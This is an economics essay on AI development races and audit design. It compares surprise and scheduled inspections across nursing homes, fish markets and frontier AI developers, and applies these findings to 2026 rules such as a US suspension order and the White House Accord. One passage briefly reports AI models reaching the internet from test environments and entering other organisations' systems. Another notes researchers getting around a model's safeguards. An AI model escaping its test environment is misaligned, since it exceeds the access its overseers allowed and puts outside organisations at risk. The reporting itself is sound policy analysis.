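Real developers can slow down without stopping and can speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research does.

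What they do depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. For a constant hazard rate,

- below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

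With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At nine tenths of top speed, they would be 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research lets the firms cooperate when the danger is milder. In the middle range, a firm does worse by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader receives 0.3396 per unit of its current profit if it slows until a rival that never stops racing catches up, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing.

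As in the July paper and the running example, enough danger makes restraint possible. Unlike in the July paper, a stop doesn't have to be permanent for this to hold, because a firm that starts racing can expect its rival to do the same.

That threat works only if the rival notices. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and a competitor may see only the released ones. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between development and release, a firm can race in secret for the length of the delay and build a lead that its rival can't later remove. The less danger the firms see, the shorter the delay must be for pacing to last. With the values above and a constant hazard rate, their formula allows a delay of up to 0.61 units of time if the hazard rate is 0.9, but only 0.20 if it is 0.7.

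### Players who fell behind

Real people may respond differently to a rival's caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online as rival companies. They analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, many times what a round paid.

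Unsafe choices raised the winner's chance of a setback that wiped out its earnings. A player who chose unsafe development every time faced the maximum chance, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers preregistered a prediction that players facing a 90% maximum would make fewer unsafe choices than those facing 60%, but they found no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict unsafe choices either.

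The positive results come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 later-round decisions. Among players who had just chosen safe development and were tied in the race, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 84% higher if the opponent had just chosen it (p = 0.002). When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe development by about 26%. This second result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the model left out the players' first choices (p = 0.113).

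The title claims more than these estimates support. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the same model gives a slightly higher chance of another unsafe choice when they were ahead. The response to the opponent's last move is the more robust finding, but it is still an association, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

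The experiment can't test whether a shared disaster cancels out, because the setback hit only the player who took the risk. But it is relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms respond to what they see their rivals do. Players could see every move, and they tended to match their rival's recklessness or caution. A regulator who made only the reckless moves visible could therefore encourage more recklessness.

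### What rivals should learn from an audit

An audit whose findings rivals can read exposes a firm to penalties and lets the other firm see whether restraint is mutual. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that information can end a race even without a fine.

Randomly timed audits would produce news at random times, at a constant average rate, if each one revealed at once whether a firm had stopped. At 8% trust, increasing audits from one every three years on average to one every year would turn possible cooperation into a certain race. Monthly audits would make cooperation possible again, but the guarantee would only limit the chance that two rational firms race for ever to 38%. If the audits, or anything else, also raised trust from 8% to 20%, yearly audits would lower that limit to 25%. A regulator may therefore achieve more by giving firms reason to believe that their rivals would stop than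 by auditing them more often.

Such audits help only if they cover unreleased models, since a company can use those to build a secret lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside a company, and name METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In their model, such evaluators shorten the delay before a rival learns the truth and widen the range of dangers over which pacing can last.

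Tan gives a reason for such evaluators to be careful about how much they publish. Reliable monitoring reassures a firm as long as it shows that the rival is years from deployment. Near the end of the race, it may show that the rival is about to win, and the firm that is behind may then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a shared prize, so that coming second is bearable.

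The two predictions concern different information. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn that a rival has stopped, whereas firms in Tan's learn how close a rival is to finishing. An auditor could certify that a company has kept to an agreed pace without disclosing how capable its best model is. That would give rivals most of the reassurance and alarm them less, although they would still draw conclusions from a missing certificate.

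## Choose between surprise audits and scheduled audits

An audit penalises a firm only if the auditor finds a breach. The random freeze and shutdown in the running example hit every firm whatever its conduct, so a firm gained nothing by being careful. A careful firm can ignore audits, so the regulator can choose the dates that best deter a careless one. Surprise audits often deter better than scheduled ones when firms must sustain an effort, such as staffing a nursing home. A single irreversible release is harder to police because it may happen before a randomly timed audit. In this section, rushing means deploying at a lower threshold than a firm would if it faced the same audits but had no rivals.

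Suppose an auditor arrives with a hazard rate of 10% a year and permanently closes any system that its owner hasn't tested properly. At a market level of 0.64, a tested system with the market to itself is worth 37.5 × 0.64 = 24, while an untested one is worth 7.9 × 0.64 = 5. The owner would therefore pay up to 19 for testing. If the shutdown instead closed every system, tested or not, both would be worth 5 and the owner would pay nothing for testing.

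If testing costs 5, firms will comply, and the expense delays them as much as a certain penalty of 5 would. The first of two rivals deploys at 0.55 and a lone firm at 0.96, so the rivals rush as much as before relative to a lone firm. Any audits strict enough to make firms test would have this effect, whether or not the firms could predict the dates. Predictability matters because it affects how many audits the regulator needs.

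### Inspect researchers on schedule and plant operators by surprise

Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* models an agent who works on a long project for a principal, such as an investor or a regulator, who can't see how hard the agent works. Work makes a breakthrough more likely and a breakdown less likely, and either event ends the project. An inspection reveals any past shirking, in which case the principal ends the project. The principal wants the cheapest inspection dates that keep the agent working. Predictable dates are best if work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random dates are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns.

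The result arises because the agent's behaviour affects how long the project is likely to last, and therefore how much a later punishment matters. The principal pays for a future inspection only if no breakthrough has ended the project, so it discounts the cost at r + λG, where r is the interest rate and λG is the hazard rate of a breakthrough when the agent works. An agent who shirks loses from a future inspection only if no breakdown comes first, so it discounts the loss at r + λB, where λB is the hazard rate of a breakdown when the agent shirks.

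Randomizing an inspection date while keeping its average the same raises the present value of both the principal's cost and the shirker's loss, because bringing an inspection forward raises present value more than delaying it by the same amount lowers it. The increase is larger at the higher discount rate, so randomness adds more to the shirker's loss if λB is larger than λG, and more to the principal's cost if λG is larger.

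Two invented examples, both with an interest rate of 10%, show the size of the effect. A researcher receives funding worth 1 a year, working or not. Work produces a breakthrough at a hazard rate of 0.9 a year, and the funding then ends. Working is therefore worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 1, while idling for ever would be worth 1/0.1 = 10. A researcher who idles until an inspection τ years away collects

10 × (1 − e^(−0.1τ)),

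which equals 1 when τ is 1.05 years. An inspection every 1.05 years is therefore just enough. If inspections arrive at random with hazard rate γ, idling is worth 1/(0.1 + γ), so γ must be 0.9, an average wait of 1.11 years. The two schedules are about equally frequent, but 61% of hard-working researchers finish before the first fixed inspection, which the funder then never has to pay for. A random inspection may come in the first few weeks.

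A plant operator earns 1 a year while maintaining the plant and 3 a year while neglecting it. Neglect causes accidents at a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and an accident closes the plant. At a discount rate of 0.1, maintenance is worth 1/0.1 = 10 and neglect is worth 3/(0.1 + 0.1) = 15. The regulator can deter neglect with a fixed inspection every 5.5 years, or with random inspections that come once in ten years on average. Random inspections can be less frequent because one that might come next month is a stronger threat than one due in 5.5 years, by which time a neglectful operator has a 42% chance of having already lost the plant to an accident.

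| | Researcher | Plant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between fixed inspections | 1.05 years | 5.5 years |
| Average gap between random inspections | 1.11 years | 10 years |
| Total cost of fixed inspections | 0.54 | 1.37 |
| Total cost of random inspections | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The costs are in today's money and assume that each inspection costs 1. If λG and λB were equal, the two kinds of schedule would cost the same. Ball and Knoepfle conclude that earlier economists found a general advantage in random inspections because of a special assumption about what inspectors can see. In the earlier models, what an agent does today doesn't affect the incentive to work tomorrow. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, an agent who has already shirked expects to fail the next inspection, so has less reason to start working.

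Real inspectors also miss some shirking. If shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, an agent who has just passed an inspection would probably pass another a week later, so the principal should space inspections apart. If a neglectful operator leaves evidence at a hazard rate of 1 a year, the best policy is to leave the operator alone for 2.4 years after each inspection and then inspect at exactly that point with a probability of about 27%. If no inspection happens then, the principal should inspect at random from that point on, with a hazard rate of 13% a year. If breakdowns depended less on the agent's work, fixed dates would be best even for maintenance. But if the agent can remove the evidence by working hard just before an inspection, surprise becomes valuable again.

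### Deter the firm or learn about it

A regulator may also want to know how good a firm is, for example to advise the firm's customers. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) combines this purpose with deterrence. In its model, a firm's quality changes at random moments, and effort makes it more likely to improve. The regulator publishes the result of each inspection, and the firm's income depends on its reputation, so the regulator doesn't need fines.

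Suppose such moments come once a year on average, the interest rate is 10%, and full effort costs half of what a firm with a perfect reputation earns. A good result is worth 1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.91 more to the firm than a bad one, because its effect on reputation fades as quality changes again. With fixed reviews, the firm has least reason to make an effort just after a review. Effort pays at that point only if

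0.91 × e^(−1.1τ) ≥ 0.5,

which requires a review every 6.5 months. With random inspections at hazard rate m, the condition is

0.91 × m/(1.1 + m) ≥ 0.5,

so m must be 1.34 a year, or one inspection every nine months on average. Random timing saves more than a quarter of the visits because the incentive never weakens.

Random inspections are a poor way to gather information, though. At this rate, about 11% of inspections come within a month of the previous one, when the regulator has little to learn, and about 13% come more than 18 months after it. Varas and colleagues find that a regulator who cares about both information and incentives should divide firms into two groups. Recently inspected firms get a "holiday" of fixed length without inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some of them immediately and moves the rest into a pool, from which it picks firms at random regardless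 of how long they have been there. A regulator who cares only about information inspects every firm when its holiday ends, while one who cares only about incentives gives no holidays.

The two theories seem to give opposite advice about safety because they address different problems. Ball and Knoepfle recommend surprise inspections for people who guard a nuclear plant. Guards know whether they are awake, but the inspector doesn't and has to make sure they stay awake. Varas and colleagues point to aircraft, which the US aviation authority has mechanics check after a set number of flight hours. An airline already has strong reasons to avoid a crash, so the inspection is there to find a crack that nobody has noticed.

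### Nursing homes that can guess when the inspector is due

Unannounced inspections can still be predictable. US states must inspect nursing homes without warning at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, report that 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A manager therefore has much less reason to worry about an inspection 20 weeks after the last one than 50 weeks after it.

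Researchers usually see how well a firm complies only on the day of an inspection. Nursing homes also send the government daily payroll records and regular assessments of every patient, so Gandhi and colleagues could follow the homes between inspections. They combined staffing from 2017 to 2019 with measures of care, such as how many patients received antipsychotic drugs, into an index of effort, and compared the index with patients' survival from 2013 to 2019.

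Effort rose sharply in the week of an inspection. It then declined but stayed above its lowest level for about 20 weeks, the period when inspectors may return to check that a home has corrected its faults. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and climbed again as the next inspection approached. Patients' four-week survival followed the same pattern. The swings were small, but a one-standard-deviation increase in effort was associated with 5.4% lower mortality.

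These data are observational, so healthier patients might have happened to arrive when effort was high. Gandhi and colleagues found no sign of this. Survival predicted from patients' condition before admission hardly changed over the inspection cycle. Homes in states with shorter cycles also increased their effort sooner, as we would expect if they were responding to the risk of inspection.

Each further increase in the risk of inspection added less effort than the one before (a concave relation), so spreading the same total risk evenly over the year should raise average effort. No home has ever faced a completely even risk, so Gandhi and colleagues built a model of how a home chooses its effort, fitted it to the observed pattern, and simulated other schedules. All the figures in the next table, including those for the current schedule, come from these simulations because every real home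 expects inspections.

| Simulated schedule | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 886 | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable, same frequency | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fully predictable, same frequency | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current pattern, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| Unpredictable, 25% more inspections | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Unpredictable timing saves 10% more lives than the current schedule with the same number of inspections, and fully predictable timing saves 12.9% fewer. The last column shows how much regulators know about a home's current quality, from 0% (nothing) to 100% (its exact quality). Unpredictable timing lowers this figure by 1.5 points, or 2.7% of the information regulators have now, because some homes go a long time without an inspection. A regulator would have to value each of those points at about 62 lives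 a year to prefer the current schedule.

So the trade-off that Varas and colleagues describe exists here, but it is very one-sided. Gandhi and colleagues estimate the gain from unpredictability at 88 to 96 lives. That range reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, not about whether the model is right, and the estimate assumes that homes would understand the new schedule and adjust to it fully. They also state in their introduction that extra inspections save 50% more lives when inspections are unpredictable than under the current schedule. Their simulated figures imply only about 9% more, since a 25% increase in inspections saves 247 further lives when inspections are unpredictable and 226 under the current schedule.

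Much shorter warnings also help firms. In Los Angeles County, several food businesses often share a building, and an inspector who visits one may go on to others the same day, so the first visit can warn the rest. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared inspections of the same business on different days, for 1,913 such businesses. When a business received the only inspection in its building that day, the inspector found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. The true effect of a warning is probably larger, because even on days with several inspections the first business gets no warning. The comparison shows that surprise gives inspectors a more accurate picture, but it doesn't directly show that kitchens would be cleaner if every visit were a surprise.

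### Fish sellers who learned the inspectors' routine

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a field experiment in Chile that compared inspections on a regular timetable with inspections on varying days. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. In September 2015, researchers worked with the national fisheries agency to vary its inspections of street markets. The sellers travel in groups, each of which sets up in different neighbourhoods on different days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 groups to receive inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a regular timetable and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

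The researchers measured illegal sales by sending people posing as shoppers to ask for hake. Predictable inspections reduced the chance that a stall would sell it by 6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Unpredictable inspections reduced it by 19 points, and the difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Sales also fell steeply over the month in markets without inspections, and only 23 groups had no inspections, so the comparison between predictable and unpredictable inspections is more reliable than either figure alone.

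Some sellers adapted by keeping hake in a cooler behind the stall and selling it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and told inspectors that they had frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors tended to accept this excuse. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks. After inspections began, the shoppers found no stall using them in uninspected markets far from any inspected one. An earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, reports that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination.

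Sellers on a predictable timetable also sold more hake in the markets that inspectors didn't visit. The agency chose which markets to visit within each group's route, so this part of the evidence isn't experimental. It still suggests that the regular timetable failed partly because it left some markets uninspected, and not just because sellers knew the date.

More frequent visits seemed to work less well than weekly ones, reducing sales by 7 points compared with 16, but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak plausibly suggest that sellers who met inspectors more often learned the inspectors' weaknesses faster. Unpredictable visits cost the agency about 10% more than regular ones because it had to keep inspectors on call for longer.

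Their model also includes a case in which unpredictability fails. Suppose a seller gains 1 from selling hake in a market, can hide it at a cost of 0.1, and faces a fine of 18, which hiding avoids 70% of the time. Selling hidden fish pays if

0.9 > chance of a visit × 18 × 0.3,

that is, if the chance of a visit is below about 17%. An agency that can visit one of two markets a quarter of the time has a choice. If it splits its visits evenly, the chance is 12.5% in each market and sellers keep selling in both. If it sends every visit to the same market, sales stop there. The nursing homes responded to every increase in risk, so spreading the risk worked. Sellers who respond only above a certain level may ignore a risk that the agency has spread too thinly.

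### When a rival may win first

Neither the nursing homes nor the fish sellers were racing to be first, and the theories include only one firm. Adding a rival can reverse Ball and Knoepfle's advice, even for continuing maintenance. Suppose a rival might take the plant operator's whole market, at a hazard rate of 0.1 a year if the operator neglects maintenance and 0.3 if the operator does the maintenance, which slows the plant down. Maintenance then ends the business sooner on average than neglect does, because it adds 0.2 to the hazard of losing to the rival and removes only a 0.1 hazard of an accident. Maintenance is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5 and neglect is worth 3/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 10.

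With a rival in the race, the regulator needs a scheduled audit every 0.96 years, or a random one every 1.11 years on average. Without the rival, one random audit in ten years was enough. Scheduled audits are also now slightly cheaper in total than random ones, at 2.14 compared with 2.25, because the operator's position resembles the researcher's. A regulator therefore needs many more audits and gains less from surprise in a race where careful firms tend to lose.

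### A release may be over before the auditor arrives

A firm that is about to release a product has to be careful only during a short period of testing. If auditors arrive at random with a yearly rate a, the chance that at least one comes during a period of t years is

1 − e^(−at).

Having a rival again makes a breach more tempting. In a market that opens at 0.5, leading is worth 2.4 more than following, so a firm that could secure the lead by skipping its tests would do so unless the expected penalty was at least 2.4. The expected penalty would have to be higher if skipping the tests also saved money. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter a risk-neutral firm if the auditor could detect the breach only during the testing period.

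| Audits | Chance of an audit in two weeks | Penalty needed | Chance of an audit in three months | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year, at random | 4% | 63 | 22% | 11 |
| 2 a year, at random | 7% | 32 | 39% | 6.1 |
| 4 a year, at random | 14% | 17 | 63% | 3.8 |
| 12 a year, at random | 37% | 6.5 | 95% | 2.5 |
| 52 a year, at random | 86% | 2.8 | almost 100% | 2.4 |
| One for every release | 100% | 2.4 | 100% | 2.4 |

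A yearly surprise audit has a 4% chance of falling during a two-week test. The regulator would need about 60 audits a year to raise that chance to 90%. It could instead set a penalty of 63, more than six times the cost of deployment, but a firm with few assets might be unable to pay it.

A late audit can't undo an irreversible release, but it can still punish the breach if the evidence survives. With one audit a year on average and the running example's interest rate of 3%, an eventual penalty deters the firm 1/(1 + 0.03) = 97% as much as an immediate one. If the firm's test records tend to disappear at the same rate as auditors arrive, the figure falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 0.03) = 49%. Doubling the number of audits would raise it to only 66%, so a regulator would do better to make firms keep their records.

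An audit triggered by every release always comes in time. If the firm can't release a product until it passes, the auditor can also stop an unsafe product instead of only punishing the firm later. This doesn't have to take more audits than random visits would. A firm that makes four releases a year and tests each for two weeks is testing for eight weeks out of 52, so about 85% of randomly dated visits would find no test in progress. Four audits triggered by the releases would cover all four releases.

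A regulator with too few auditors to check every release can still use surprise, by auditing randomly chosen releases rather than auditing on random dates. With 20 releases and four audits a year, each release has a 20% chance of an audit, compared with 14% if the audits fall on random dates. The regulator should choose which releases to audit only after the firm has declared its testing complete. Otherwise the firm could skip the tests whenever it knew that no audit was coming.

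As with other scheduled audits, the firm knows when a release audit will come and can prepare for it. Preparation does no harm if the firm makes the product safe. It is a problem if the firm can change the product after passing, or privately use a more dangerous unreleased version, much as the fish sellers kept hake in a cooler behind the stall. Random visits after and between releases are better suited to finding such breaches, which may continue for months.

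A compulsory audit before release can also make firms race to apply for the audit. If the auditor can examine only one product at a time and takes them in order of application, the firm that applies first will be the first to release. Each firm then has a reason to submit an unfinished product to secure its place in the queue. The regulator can reduce this pressure by examining rival products at the same time, or by sending a firm that fails to the back of the queue.

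## Apply the test to frontier AI developers

At the end of 2026, most of the rules facing frontier AI developers had known dates and small penalties. The exception was a US government order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw two new models from every customer without warning. By the reasoning of the earlier sections, the threat of such an order should delay public releases slightly, but it gives developers little reason to test more carefully and some reason to keep a new model for private use. In this section, rushing means releasing a model sooner than the same developer would under the same rules with no rivals.

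### Where the running example fits, and where it doesn't

The frontier has more developers than the two firms in the running example. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). With four or five developers, the second to release may soon have to share the market with a third, so second place is probably worth less than in the example and the pressure to lead is greater.

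The example also gives the leader a very long lead, because the follower enters only once the market has grown fivefold, which may take decades or never happen. Frontier developers overtake each other within months. If a leader at 0.37 had the market to itself for only nine days, the lead would earn it an extra 0.65 × 0.37 × 9/365, or about 0.006, compared with a deployment cost of 10. In Gan's model of three developers, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5, and a nine-day head start by about 1.02. Racing over days makes sense only if the first release wins something that lasts, such as customers who rarely switch.

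Followers' cost of catching up is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes retesting a set of software vulnerabilities that the company's new model had found. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. This was one routine task, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not exceptional.

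In theory, developers should rush less if they can easily copy each other. Gan finds that if every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. But real developers publish late and keep much of their research private.

A developer can reverse a release only if it hasn't published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic, for example, switched Fable 5 off in June and on again in July. Most of the money has usually gone into training by the time a developer decides whether to release a model, and this affects what a surprise from the regulator can achieve.

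Suppose the market level is 0.5 and two rivals have each spent 9 of a total cost of 10 on training, leaving 1 to spend on release. The market thresholds for release are proportional to the remaining cost, so they are 0.037 for the first firm and 0.18 for the second, and both release at once. An unexpected charge of 5 raises the thresholds to 0.22 and 1.10, which delays only the second release. Had the firms expected the charge before training, neither would have started training until the market reached 0.55. A regulator who wants to slow the first firm therefore has to make the threat credible before training starts.

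The example treats public release as the risky act, which is doubtful for AI. Mascellino describes four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, as well as similar testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. Delaying public release would not have prevented any of these incidents.

Economists differ on whether to count danger from an AI model before its release. Gan counts danger from both training a stronger model and using it. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their progress, they assume that a hidden model creates no profit or danger until it is released. Their warning that secrecy undermines mutual restraint therefore leaves out any harm a model might do inside the company.

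### Three releases in nine days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. It looks like a race, but chance alone could produce such a cluster fairly often. If three companies each release one model on a random day of a given period, and w is nine days as a fraction of that period, the chance that all three releases fall within nine days of each other is

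3w² − 2w³.

That comes to about 22% if each company releases a model every 30 days and 3% if each does so every 90 days. Anyone who searches several past quarters for the busiest fortnight will find clusters even more often.

The companies may also have chosen November for the same reasons, such as new chips or customers' annual budgets. And they may have been watching one another without rushing. For example, a company might delay a finished model until a rival's launch so that the rival doesn't get all the attention. To show rushing, we would need to know when each model was ready, which tests its developer had planned, and whether news of a rival led the developer to drop any of them.

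The cluster can't have been an attempt to beat the Accord's deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the September text contained no dates, and the White House didn't publish any until December.

### Shorter tests, and promises with an exit

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months in the past, including six months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the change partly to automated testing, which could be true, since automation can make tests much faster. The report is stronger evidence that tests became shorter than that they became worse, and it doesn't show how much of the change was due to rivals rather than better tools.

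According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. But they did this "in the weeks leading up to the launch", and 50 people can put in 2,000 hours in one working week, so the total doesn't show whether testers had enough time to notice problems that emerge slowly. Anthropic also moved staff to double the number of researchers working on these safeguards in the last month. That could reflect either care or an unwillingness to delay the launch.

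Some companies' policies allow weaker safeguards if a rival goes first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a risk someone else had created. Companies revise these policies often, so these terms may change.

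The exceptions arise when developers would share a disaster. One careless release could then lower the standards of every developer that follows. But a developer that expects to save money on safeguards by releasing second has less reason to release first, although a modest saving made little difference in the running example.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners to defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received an order that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

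The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the letter contained no details, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, set out the legal uncertainty in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, a notice from the Commerce Department telling a particular company that it needs an export licence. They asked 12 questions, including what evidence the department required, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and who could restore access. They also asked what guidance developers could use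 to tell whether their systems might be restricted next.

The order was therefore unpredictable in its timing, target and grounds. It had no exemption for products already in use, and in the running example a random rule slows the race because it lacks that exemption. But the order did not apply to Anthropic's older models. A developer could avoid this kind of order by staying slightly behind the frontier, so it threatens the leader more than the follower.

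A rough calculation suggests how much this might matter. The suspension lasted about 18 days, and Fable 5.2 appeared 153 days after Fable 5. If a model earns most of its money before its successor arrives, the suspension cost about 12% of what Fable 5 could earn. Suppose a leader in the running example expects to lose that share of its product's value, while the follower loses nothing. The leader's product is worth L + 10 before subtracting its cost, so the threshold is where

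L − 0.12 × (L + 10) = F,

which gives a market level of 0.45 instead of 0.37. If the leader sees only a one-in-four chance of suspension, the threshold is 0.38. For a risk-neutral firm, a certain loss of 3% would have the same effect. If the follower expected the same proportional loss as the leader, a certain suspension would raise the threshold only to 0.42.

The calculation assumes that suspensions end quickly, but a developer can't count on that. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Commerce reserved the right to change the licence requirements when it allowed some companies to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. A small chance of a suspension lasting most of a model's commercial life could deter a cautious developer far more than the average loss suggests.

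The order did less to encourage care. If Anthropic's account is right, weaker models already on sale could do what had alarmed the government. Anthropic also says government testers judged its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". A developer that expected orders like this regardless of its safeguards would have no reason to spend more on them. But Anthropic is not a neutral source, and it did improve its filter to get the models back.

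### From a sudden order to private criteria

After the June order, the government became more involved before models went on sale. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had already described the White House as preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. When Anthropic's models returned, the company promised designated agencies expanded early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The timing doesn't prove that the order against Anthropic caused the greater involvement.

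In August the administration reviewed its finished model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller developers were also unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

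If the criteria are private, only the companies that have seen them can predict the decisions. In the models of ambiguity, a firm that doesn't know the odds waits longer and may lose the lead to one that does. Secrecy could therefore reduce the number of competitors by holding back the companies that were already behind, while the leaders release on almost the same dates as before.

Review before release can slow the leaders too if it takes time or money and a rival can't use the delay to get ahead. A developer that could resubmit the next day at no cost would have no reason to wait, like the applicants in Nguyen Huu's model.

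### An accord with fixed dates and no penalties

The White House Accord is nearly the opposite of the June order. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies have agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start work up to a month before the standards are due.

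The Accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Developers gain nothing by releasing a model before the deadline, because older models are not exempt and companies that miss the deadline face no stated penalty. The Accord therefore should not speed up releases or delay them much.

Gan applies the model of three developers to the Accord and concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, because each developer can still choose how much computing power to use for making models more capable. Audits might reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work. Raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe in the race from 75% to 53.6%, but the developers respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to the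 remaining 75%. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the probability would be 4.1%.

If audits instead make safety research more productive, developers again speed up, which offsets between 26% and 34% of the gain in safety. Gan does not model monitoring, so the figures exclude the good an auditor could do by finding a serious fault and getting it fixed. The conclusion that developers speed up is more robust, because it follows from what the Accord leaves out.

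### Laws with published dates

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set a clear boundary for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers have had to document and disclose information about the models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

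This is grandfathering with an expiry date, and it is worth little in the running example, where delaying a charge of 5 for two years at 3% interest saves a firm about 0.3. But frontier models age quickly, and a developer might retire one before the two years are over. The delay would then exempt that model entirely. Its successor would get no such benefit, so by hurrying, a developer could escape the charge for one generation at most.

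OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. If either company had valued the exemption highly, it would have had a strong reason to launch a week earlier. These dates are some evidence against a rush, but two releases can't settle the question, because the models may not have been ready in July. A proper test would count releases in the weeks around 2 August and compare that count with the same companies' usual pace and with releases by developers that do not sell in Europe.

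California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and publish a report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. Unusually, the law also covers private use, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

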